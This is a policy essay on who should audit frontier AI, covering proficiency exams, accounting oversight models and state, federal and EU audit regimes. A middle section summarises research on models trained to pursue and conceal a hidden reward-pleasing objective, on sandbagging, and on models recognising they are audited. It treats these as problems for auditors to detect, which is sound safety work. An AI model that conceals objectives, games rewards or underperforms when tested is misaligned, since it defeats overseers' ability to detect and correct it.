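| Proficiency test | Gives the auditor a case to which the examiner knows the answer | Problems unlike those in the test, and whether the auditor reports honestly to a paying client |

Credentials are the easiest evidence of competence to check, but also the weakest. Fathom says the credentials now available in AI assurance often prove very little. Even accounting, an established profession, has trouble with them. In 2022 the firm EY paid a $100 million penalty in the United States after many of its auditors cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for accountants.

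Witnessed audits and re-performance both require the developer to give another outsider access. Re-performance worked for chimney readings in Gujarat, but an accreditor repeating METR's work at Anthropic would need the same model versions and internal documents, and several people as capable as METR's staff.

An accreditor can give auditors a proficiency test without a developer's permission, and medicine has used such tests for decades. Under a 1988 law, American medical laboratories receive samples whose correct results the examiner knows. For most tests, there are three rounds a year with five samples each, and a laboratory must get at least 80% right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can lose permission to run that test but continue running others.

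The weakness of this system is that a laboratory knows which samples are tests and can take special care with them. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by disguising some test samples as ordinary police cases. Disguising tests would be harder with an AI evaluator, because it has only a few clients and talks to their staff.

In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST began to offer something similar for AI models. Developers submit a model, and NIST runs it on data that no model has been trained on and publishes the results (ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026)). This tests the models, not their evaluators. To test an evaluator, someone would have to build a model with a known fault and see whether the evaluator finds it.

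### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover that a model was pursuing a hidden objective.

Marks and colleagues chose an aim related to how developers train models. During training, a program called a reward model scores the model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The researchers wrote documents describing about 50 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

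Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it, but not what it was or how the model had been trained. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find it.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and used an interpretability tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The training data helped greatly because it contained the invented documents. A team that found odd behaviour with chocolate could search the data for the reason.

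Auditors may well need white-box access, but four teams are too few to show it. If one team had been bound to fail whatever its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. The exercise also doesn't show that the fourth team was less competent, since it had a harder task. An accreditation exam would therefore have to give every candidate the same access.

### Whether such an exercise could license evaluators

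One planted model is not enough for an exam. Suppose an able team finds 80% of planted aims and a weak team finds 40%. If an exam has n models, a candidate must solve at least k of them to pass, and p is her chance with each, then:

chance of passing = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of n. The formula assumes that success with one model doesn't affect the chance of success with the next.

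| Exam | Able team passes | Weak team passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, must find the aim | 80% | 40% |
| 5 models, must solve 4 | 74% | 9% |
| 10 models, must solve 7 | 88% | 5% |

The ten-model exam separates the teams well, but at three days per model it takes 30 days, longer than AEF-1's 20 business days for a real evaluation. The exam would also have to include some ordinary models, because otherwise a team could do well by treating every model as suspicious and later condemn a developer's harmless model.

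Researchers have since built more material of this kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the format to models that deliberately do badly in tests. AuditBench, a collection released in early 2026, has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. It is meant for comparing auditing tools and would not work as an exam, because it is public and candidates could study it beforehand. A licensing body would need secret models, and would have to replace them as candidates revealed details about them. No accreditor seems to have tried this yet.

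A larger doubt is that a team could become excellent at finding aims planted by other researchers and still be poor at finding real ones. A model that developed an unwanted aim by accident would have no documents in its training data that describe the aim. It might also be far more capable than the exam models and recognise that it was being audited.

Even so, the exercise is better evidence of skill than a degree or a list of clients, and examiners could adapt it to test for problems other than hidden aims. They could give a biosecurity firm a fictional developer's safety argument that contains a fatal error about cell culture, or give an accounting firm a fictional company's records with one model release missing. Firms could then qualify separately for each scope. But these exams test only whether a firm can find problems, not whether it would report them in a real audit, because a firm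 taking an exam has no reason to hide what it finds.

### An auditor of auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects real financial audits. The US Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed. It is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its standards. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. They choose particular audits, read the files and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

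In 2022, the inspectors concluded that in 40% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Among audits by the Big Four, it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

The inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct, so these figures don't mean that two in five American companies publish false accounts. But the auditors are trained accountants working to agreed standards in a profession more than a century old, and they know that an inspector may read the file. AI auditors have none of those advantages, so an honest overseer would probably find a good deal wrong with their work too.

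Oversight appears to improve audits, despite the high deficiency rates. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that let the American inspectors visit with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors whom the inspectors could visit were more likely to warn that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and allowed less manipulation of profits. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment.

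Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also want it to adapt as fast as private companies do, though needing government approval might slow it down. Until it exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for published assessments of how good the audits are. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them, because companies now either produce the evaluations behind their safety claims or choose who does.

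The PCAOB inspects only a sample of the audits of thousands of listed companies, so an auditor can't know which of her files an inspector will ask for. An AI overseer would have a handful of frontier developers to cover, so it could inspect every major audit. That would be more thorough, but its inspectors would see every developer's secrets, and each developer would worry about them leaving to work for a competitor.

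### Criteria set too early

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, even though METR would be well placed to get accredited. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence, because standards can't develop out of private judgements.

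If she is right, an accreditor that wrote criteria for loss-of-control audits today would be certifying skill in methods that may not work. Evaluators would have to learn those methods to keep their accreditation, which would leave them less time to look for better ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A developer whose model had caused a disaster could point out that an accredited auditor had passed it.

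This objection is much weaker in network security, where an examiner can check whether a team got into a system. That is a reason to start accreditation with network security and hold off on accreditation for loss of control.

### Small evaluators and the accreditor's own expertise

Accreditation takes time and money, which large firms can spare more easily. The Big Four accounting firms have departments for dealing with regulators, while evaluators such as METR are tiny by comparison. Firms that are competent in audit process will probably qualify first, while the small organisations that know how to test models spend months on paperwork or give up.

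In accounting, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the American market after the 2002 reforms. The firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got better audits afterwards. Losing small evaluators might not improve AI audits in the same way, because some of the best AI evaluators are small. Proficiency tests would suit them better than a review of written procedures, since a team of six can find an objective planted in a model without having a compliance department, though a 30-day exam would still be a burden.

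The accreditor also has to know enough to judge the people it examines. The PCAOB's founding law requires that exactly two of the five board members be, or have been, certified public accountants. Outsiders therefore have the majority, while the inspectors who do the detailed work are mostly experienced auditors. This keeps the profession from controlling its overseer, but staff still move between the PCAOB and the firms it inspects. KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB, and they obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG then reviewed some of those audit files again. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal exams.

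An AI accreditor would recruit from a much smaller pool, and its assessors might have to judge former colleagues. A proficiency test also helps here because the examiner knows the answer and doesn't need to be more skilled than the candidate. Experts still have to design the test, but a few of them can write one for many candidates.

### A standing standards board

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) accept that fixed criteria go out of date, but they think the answer is a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors should work.

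An audit standard can fail in several ways. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to interpret images and then to produce them, so a standard written for the first version would not have covered most of what the later one could do. People assumed that models which only produce text could not carry out long projects, until a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a model in early 2023 and had them work through plans. And a model that poses no biological risk today may pose one later, without changing, because someone else releases a better tool for designing proteins.

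Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product, including its safety culture, meaning whether employees notice dangers and feel able to act on them. No list of tests covers that, so the board would let auditors adapt their methods. It would also keep consulting auditors, governments and the public, rather than ask for comments once and publish. Manheim and colleagues note that independent bodies maintain standards in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, and they distrust standards that an industry writes for itself. AEF-1 is doubtful on those grounds because evaluators wrote it, although evaluators are not the developers.

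The proposal is a good answer to the complaint that criteria become outdated, but if the requirements change every few months, an accreditation from January may mean little by June, and small evaluators would have to keep requalifying. Companies would also have more reason to try to capture a board with wide discretion. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured regulators in other industries, and aviation had a standing regulator when Boeing's reviewers came under pressure over the 737 MAX.

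If nobody knows how to measure the risk that a model will escape control, an accreditation board also can't solve that by revising its guidance every month. It could, however, refuse to accredit anyone to assess that risk until it had an exam that could distinguish good evaluators from bad ones. A firm accredited for network security would then have to tell its client that its accreditation didn't cover its opinion on whether a model has hidden aims.

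## What laws and agreements require of AI auditors

In most places, anyone can sell AI audits without accreditation. California is the first American state to regulate who may do the work, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

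Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit from 2028 but sets few conditions for the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make audits compulsory and license the auditors. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which includes criteria for outside evaluators. Connecticut has enacted a small pilot scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs). In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

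### The regimes side by side

The table's entries for Illinois and the FRONTIER Act are based on *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis describes the Illinois bill as the legislature passed it and the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

| Regime | Is an audit compulsory? | Who qualifies, and with what expertise? | Who chooses and pays? | Which conflicts are barred? | Who can remove an auditor? |
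|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone who registers; the team must have the necessary skills between them | The audited company | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; recent employees who worked on the subject | The Government Operations Agency; complaints about accountants go to their own board |
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors the state designates for expertise in assessing AI risks | The audited company | Fees that depend on the result; dependence on the company's management or operations | The Government Operations Agency |
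| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A third party that follows generally accepted auditing standards | The developer | None outright, but the report must disclose conflicts | Nobody; the state doesn't license auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | It would be, twice a year | IVOs with a federal licence | The developer | The licensing body would decide | The licensing body |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Evaluators with expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | The developer | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Nobody; the Commission supervises developers |
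| White House accord | No, it is a promise | No legal test | The developer | No legal bar | Nobody |

### Getting onto California's register

An auditor registers by sending the Government Operations Agency its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a service description of at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires no exam and sets no minimum qualification. The agency will publish what auditors send, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. This will help clients who can judge the information themselves, but many clients can't.

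The law applies only to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If Anthropic hired a firm to check whether its managers followed its safety framework, that would probably be a covered audit, because SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A test of whether a model can help a beginner grow a virus probably would not be a covered audit by itself, because it examines a model rather than an internal control.

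SB 813 uses the same term. A late draft of the bill defined it by whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and security, but legislators replaced that definition with the wording about internal controls. The change favours people trained in auditing over virologists and model testers.

AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the skills it needs, including any specialised expertise. If a covered audit dealt with biological risk, a firm without a biologist would have to find one. But the firm decides what expertise is necessary, and the agency investigates only after somebody reports a violation. Clients are unlikely to report missing expertise if they don't know the audit needed it.

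The auditor's report must also list anything in scope that she did not assess and any important gaps in her access. For example, evaluators who get four days with a model would have to list what they had no time to assess. However, the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, so customers and legislators may never see it.

### A separate route for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms have to register, but they count as meeting the law's independence and expertise standards if they follow their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures.

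Accountants must still be competent and independent under their own professional code. But if a Big Four firm sent a team that couldn't follow a developer's explanation of its safeguards, accountancy regulators would decide whether the team had known enough, whereas METR would answer directly to the Government Operations Agency for the same mistake. Accountancy regulators have long experience of judging whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, but very little of judging whether an auditor understood a language model.

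AB 1405 therefore favours generalists such as accountants, who already have the documented procedures and professional standards that registration requires, and who remain under their own regulator.

### Whom the independence rules exclude

A registered auditor may accept a reasonable fee from the company it audits but may not have other interests that would be expected to impair its independence. AB 1405 adds specific rules, which affect domain experts more than accountants.

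An auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it designed or operated for the company. A biosecurity group that had helped a developer design its virology tests could not audit those tests. A security firm such as Irregular, which has built test environments for several developers, could not audit those environments either. Because the field has so few specialists, a developer that takes advice from most of them could have nobody left to audit the result.

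The law also forbids anyone working on an audit from seeking or negotiating a job at the audited company. Under such a rule, the METR team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company would have had to leave the team or end the talks. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law has no such period, so an auditor can apply for a job as soon as the audit ends and might already be hoping for it while writing the report.

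The law does impose a wait on people who move from a developer to an auditor. They may not audit a subject for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company within the past 12 months. An engineer who trained a developer's models until last month could not audit claims about that training. She could join an audit of its network security, as long as she held no shares or other interests that compromised her. For a year, the rule excludes former insiders from the subject on which outsiders most need their help.

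### How SB 813 changed before it passed

The IVO model comes from a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. Governments would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, turned a related proposal into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that statutory rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would work more closely with the technology and could change their methods faster.

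CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the bill's successive versions. In an early one, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year periods. Each applicant would have had to explain how it would address hazards including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm its model had caused. Legislators later weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it. Only this liability shield failed, although AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the whole bill did.

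Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A court could count a careful audit in a developer's favour and give little weight to a superficial one. That gives developers some reason to hire a competent auditor, though nobody knows yet how courts will read the phrase.

The list of hazards is also gone. The Government Operations Agency now has to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics, whether it has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise", and whether it can manage conflicts of interest. The agency doesn't have to ask about biology or network security. The criteria emphasise metrics and methods, which are closest to the skills of AI evaluators, so an organisation like METR should qualify more easily than an accounting firm or a university virologist. IVOs also don't have to audit compliance,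 which suits evaluators who mainly test models.

The law has no separate designations for different hazards. A firm that proved its skill in cybersecurity could advertise the same IVO status when it assessed biological risk. The agency could prevent this by writing specialties into its criteria.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. Cybersecurity may matter as much as the other grounds, since IVOs will hold some of the developers' most valuable secrets.

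### The objection to seven commissioners

The draft of SB 813 that the committee analysed in July would have set up a commission to write standards for AI audits. Its seven members were to be the Attorney General, the president of the Board of Accountancy, an academic who studied AI safety, and one representative each from a large AI business, a smaller one, civil society and workers. The draft reserved no seat for an expert in medicine, biology or network security.

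The California Chamber of Commerce argued that this could not work. Businesses use AI in health care, finance, transport, scientific research and many other fields, and writing a good standard for each requires knowledge of that field. The Chamber wrote that "no seven individuals" could be expected to judge audit methods and risk frameworks in all of them. It pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists on separate committees over many years.

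The Chamber is right about seven people, but its argument would count against almost any board that oversees a broad industry. The five-member board that oversees American financial auditors, for example, leaves the detailed work to its inspectors. The Chamber's alternative is also slow. If a committee needed five years to agree on a test of hacking ability, developers would release many new models before the test was published. The Chamber represents businesses that the standards would have affected, so it had a reason to prefer a slow process.

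The committee suggested either giving the commission more staff or having working groups develop individual standards and recommend them to the commissioners. In such a working group, virologists and model testers could have written the standard for biological risk together. The commissioners would have needed only enough interactional expertise to understand the group's reasons and accept or reject its proposal. The committee also suggested that any standards go through the state's formal rule-making process, with public comment.

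The same round of amendments replaced the seat for the Board of Accountancy's president with one for a practising accountant with experience of assurance work on AI. The draft also required the commission to consult accountants and AI auditors who are not accountants, which it listed as separate groups.

The enacted law omits the commission and the state standards for audits. Instead, the agency writes criteria for IVOs, consulting existing standards. The working groups remain, but they now advise the agency rather than write a standard for each hazard. They must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Accountants have lost their guaranteed seat, and the list of people to consult no longer names them. Biologists and clinicians still have no guaranteed seat.

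The Chamber's objection may therefore have helped to remove the seven commissioners, but the need for expertise remains. Agency officials will have to decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means, and the only specialists they are certain to hear from work in AI. Inviting engineers from several competing companies is a partial safeguard, as it seems to have been with drug advisers who had ties to competing manufacturers. An OpenAI engineer has no reason to write criteria that favour Anthropic. But both companies will have to use auditors who meet the criteria, and both may want those auditors to be undemanding.

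### Why California regulated the auditors first

California has tried several times to make audits compulsory. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A version of SB 53 would have required an annual audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, but the final law did not. The committee found that, as of July 2026, the state had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI.

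The committee's explanation is that nobody had settled who was fit to do the audits. It quotes a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and without standards for auditors' conduct. This argument is largely true, though it also serves companies that would rather avoid audits. A state can answer the objection by registering auditors before it requires audits, but this delays the audits by several years.

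After the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that moved the deadline for IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The order also brought the register forward, probably to 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives that date, while Mondaq's summary gives it in one place and 1 May in another. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

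The order also asked for advice on whether frontier developers should have to embed IVOs in their laboratories and whether an IVO should verify the safety documents they file with the state, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Both measures would make IVO involvement mandatory, whereas the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as a voluntary framework.

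### The November recommendations

The answer came in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November that Newsom unveiled two days later. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts: Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; Rob Reich, who studies the governance of science at Stanford; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Their expertise is mainly in governance and technology, which suits them to design an oversight system but not to write a test for biological weapons risk.

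According to Random Lengths News, the report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then get the kind of evidence that METR had to leave out of its public report on Anthropic.

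Under one proposal, the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked either independence or technical expertise. The report also asks the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Another proposal would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. The surcharge would make a thorough audit slightly more expensive relative to a brief one, which would give a developer that could choose its auditor another reason to pick a cheap one.

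The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk. According to the recommendations, a system of credentialed auditors for such risks will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. The system may help with procedures and licensing, but judging a chatbot's effect on a depressed teenager would still take a psychologist. None of the proposals is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

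### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois SB 315 applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably needed. State officials may see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

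All of this is ordinary audit work, and the law requires it to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A large accounting firm could already do most of it. AI evaluators could also take part, but the committee's summary mentions no requirement to include them or specialists in any hazard. Illinois therefore favours generalists who know how to audit processes more strongly than any other regime in the table. Its auditors could confirm that a developer ran its biology test and that the right manager approved the result without being able to tell that the test was too easy.

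Illinois relies on disclosure to deal with auditors' conflicts of interest. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts they have, and how the firm managed them. The lead auditor must sign the report, which puts their reputation at risk if the audit is poor. But disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

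The federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the licensing body for IVOs. The Center would set their qualifications and conflict rules, receive their audit results, and refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted documents and access to staff. An IVO would judge both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, so it would need to know much more about the hazards than an Illinois auditor does. The Center would decide whether to require that knowledge for a licence, and it does have experience testing frontier models.

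A Republican and a Democrat sponsored the draft, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July 2026 with support from both parties. The act has not become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

A proposal Anthropic published in June would require developers to engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator", who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A single evaluator could cover all four only if it were a generalist or hired several specialists. The proposal also suggests a licensing system and public or pooled funding, which would reduce Anthropic's influence over its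 evaluators.

### The European test for evaluators

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring domain experts. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk being tested, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. For biological weapons, METR would need a biologist's help to meet both criteria, and a virologist would need help from someone experienced in testing models. For loss of control, the two kinds of expertise largely overlap, so evaluators from the AI safety field could meet both criteria themselves.

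The Code requires little accounting expertise because it concerns tests of models rather than a company's records. A developer could satisfy it with excellent virology tests even if its managers ignored the results. An auditor working under Illinois law would be more likely to notice that the results were being ignored.

Signatories can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. This second exception is reasonable in a small field, but the developer initially decides who is qualified, and a strict reading of the term could rule out every candidate. High standards of expertise can therefore reduce outside scrutiny unless someone other than the developer applies them.

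### Developers still choose their auditors

None of the laws now in force assigns auditors to developers. AI Frontiers objects that under the IVO laws and bills, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO still depends on the developer for future contracts.

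The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to find a competent assessor, whether a virologist or an accountant. This would work best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price. Few insurers could pay for a pandemic, and an insurer that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and an even larger one.

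Connecticut limits developers' choice somewhat by letting its consumer-protection department approve no more than five IVOs. An IVO's certificate can help a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. The cap limits how much a developer can shop around and lets officials get to know each IVO's work. The range of expertise available depends on which IVOs the department approves. If all of them were model testers, no company could get a certificate from an organisation that specialised in biology.

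The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, leaves developers free to choose what kind of auditor to hire. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company would therefore not break any law by hiring an accounting firm with no knowledge of biology, or a virologist with no auditing experience.

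## How to combine generalists and domain experts in one audit

Illinois would accept an accounting firm working alone, and a virologist and a model tester would qualify under the EU Code of Practice without a trained auditor. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to decide who leads it, who tests what, and who makes the final decisions on the report.

### Four ways to divide the work

A generalist can lead the audit and hire specialists, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for their second assurance level. One person then sees the whole company and can notice a risk that falls between two specialties. But if a danger never occurs to her, she won't hire anyone to look for it.

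Instead, separate auditors could each take one question and publish their own report. A biosecurity group would test whether the model helps people make dangerous viruses, and a security firm would check whether a thief could steal the model's weights. Neither could water down the other's findings. But the biosecurity group might test only the version with filters because it assumes nobody can steal the weights, and the security firm might assume a stolen model would do little harm. Both reports could be accurate and still miss the main danger, which is that someone steals the model and uses it without filters to make a virus.

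Two auditors could also work separately on the same question. This costs twice as much, but their results help to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's problems. If it has found half of all the problems, there are about 20:

estimated total = (problems A found × problems B found) ÷ problems both found = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

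Together the teams have found 16 different problems and, judging by how many of these both teams found, have probably missed about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from how many tagged fish they catch again. The estimate is too low if some problems are easy for everyone to find, and too high if the teams look in different places, as a biologist and a model tester would. The method therefore works best with two auditors of the same kind, so it can check their competence but doesn't add other expertise to the audit.

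In financial auditing, France requires large corporate groups to hire two audit firms. Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005, and later studies found no clear fall in audit quality. That may be because joint auditors mostly divide the accounts between them and don't repeat each other's work.

Finally, a public body could keep the most sensitive tests and leave the rest to private auditors. Many governments favour a public role on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts 30 provisions that require a national authority to conduct evaluations, and 23 that set up institutes, toolkits and the like without imposing obligations. A public body can make mistakes too. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would vet outside evaluators and audit the EU AI Office's own tests.

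### Which tests a public body should keep

Stein and colleagues derived a three-step method for choosing auditors from the nine auditing systems they compared:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if claims are costly to check, and if the auditor must see sensitive information. A critical audit should go to a public body or to an auditor that a public body appoints.
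2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. If there are many audits and none involves secrets, private firms have the advantage.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

One paper concludes that, for advanced AI, public bodies should take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require gray-box or white-box access. Private firms, under public supervision, could do governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks.

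The audit method also affects whom a government should hire. Where officials test complex products themselves, more of the staff are technical specialists, who make up over 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. Officials who mainly supervise private auditors can be generalists. Stein and colleagues estimate that direct testing of advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, and up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. They call these figures rough, and some of their other measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to measure public concern about an industry.

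Their reason for leaving governance audits to private firms, that established methods exist, is open to question. Whether a model has crossed a vaguely worded threshold in a company's framework is also a governance question, and nobody has a standard way to answer it. By their own first step, that part of the audit is critical, and the developer shouldn't choose who does it.

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different people can do each step. A biologist could write a virology test, model testers could run it, and all of them could interpret the results.

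*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who writes the tests and considers four options: a government, a government working with contractors, outside organisations funded by grants, and the AI company itself. It then applies nine criteria in two rounds of sorting to find test developers who are both capable and suitable. A company's own engineers might be capable of writing a test for hidden aims, but their conflict of interest would make them unsuitable if the result decided whether the company could sell the model.

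The paper's summary warns that developing a test and conducting it can be hard to separate. Hong and colleagues had to change their pass marks during their laboratory trial, so a biologist who develops a test may need to stay involved while it is conducted. Three of the people who worked on this framework also worked on the three-step method, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

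### How financial auditors use specialists

An accountant who audits a mining company can't tell how much ore is underground, so she hires a geologist. Under ISA 620, an international auditing standard, she must judge whether the geologist is competent and objective, and learn enough about the field to set the task and assess the answer. She and the geologist must also agree on the scope of the work. Afterwards she must check whether the geologist's assumptions and methods are reasonable, whether the underlying data are complete and accurate, and whether the conclusion fits her other evidence. If she isn't satisfied, she must ask the geologist for more work or do more herself.

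The accountant alone remains responsible for the audit opinion. If the geologist is wrong, she can't defend herself by saying she trusted an expert. In a clean report she normally doesn't mention the geologist, because doing so might make readers think the two shared responsibility.

The PCAOB's AS 1210, the American standard for outside specialists whom an auditor hires, is similar. If a geologist helping to audit a mining company has ties to that company, the auditor must either examine the geologist's data, assumptions and methods more thoroughly or find another specialist. This is an attractive compromise for AI audits, since a strict ban on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who know how to train large models.

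An accountant can compare last year's estimate of a mining company's ore with what the company has since dug up, but the lead auditor of an AI developer has no such check on an expert who says that a model has no hidden aims. If the expert has a conflict of interest, she would have to examine the work more closely in the area where she is least able to. AI auditors should also not copy the practice of leaving specialists out of the report, because readers need to know whether a virologist took part when they decide whether to believe a finding about viruses.

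### Judging work beyond one's own knowledge

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, their credentials and assessments by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the most useful.

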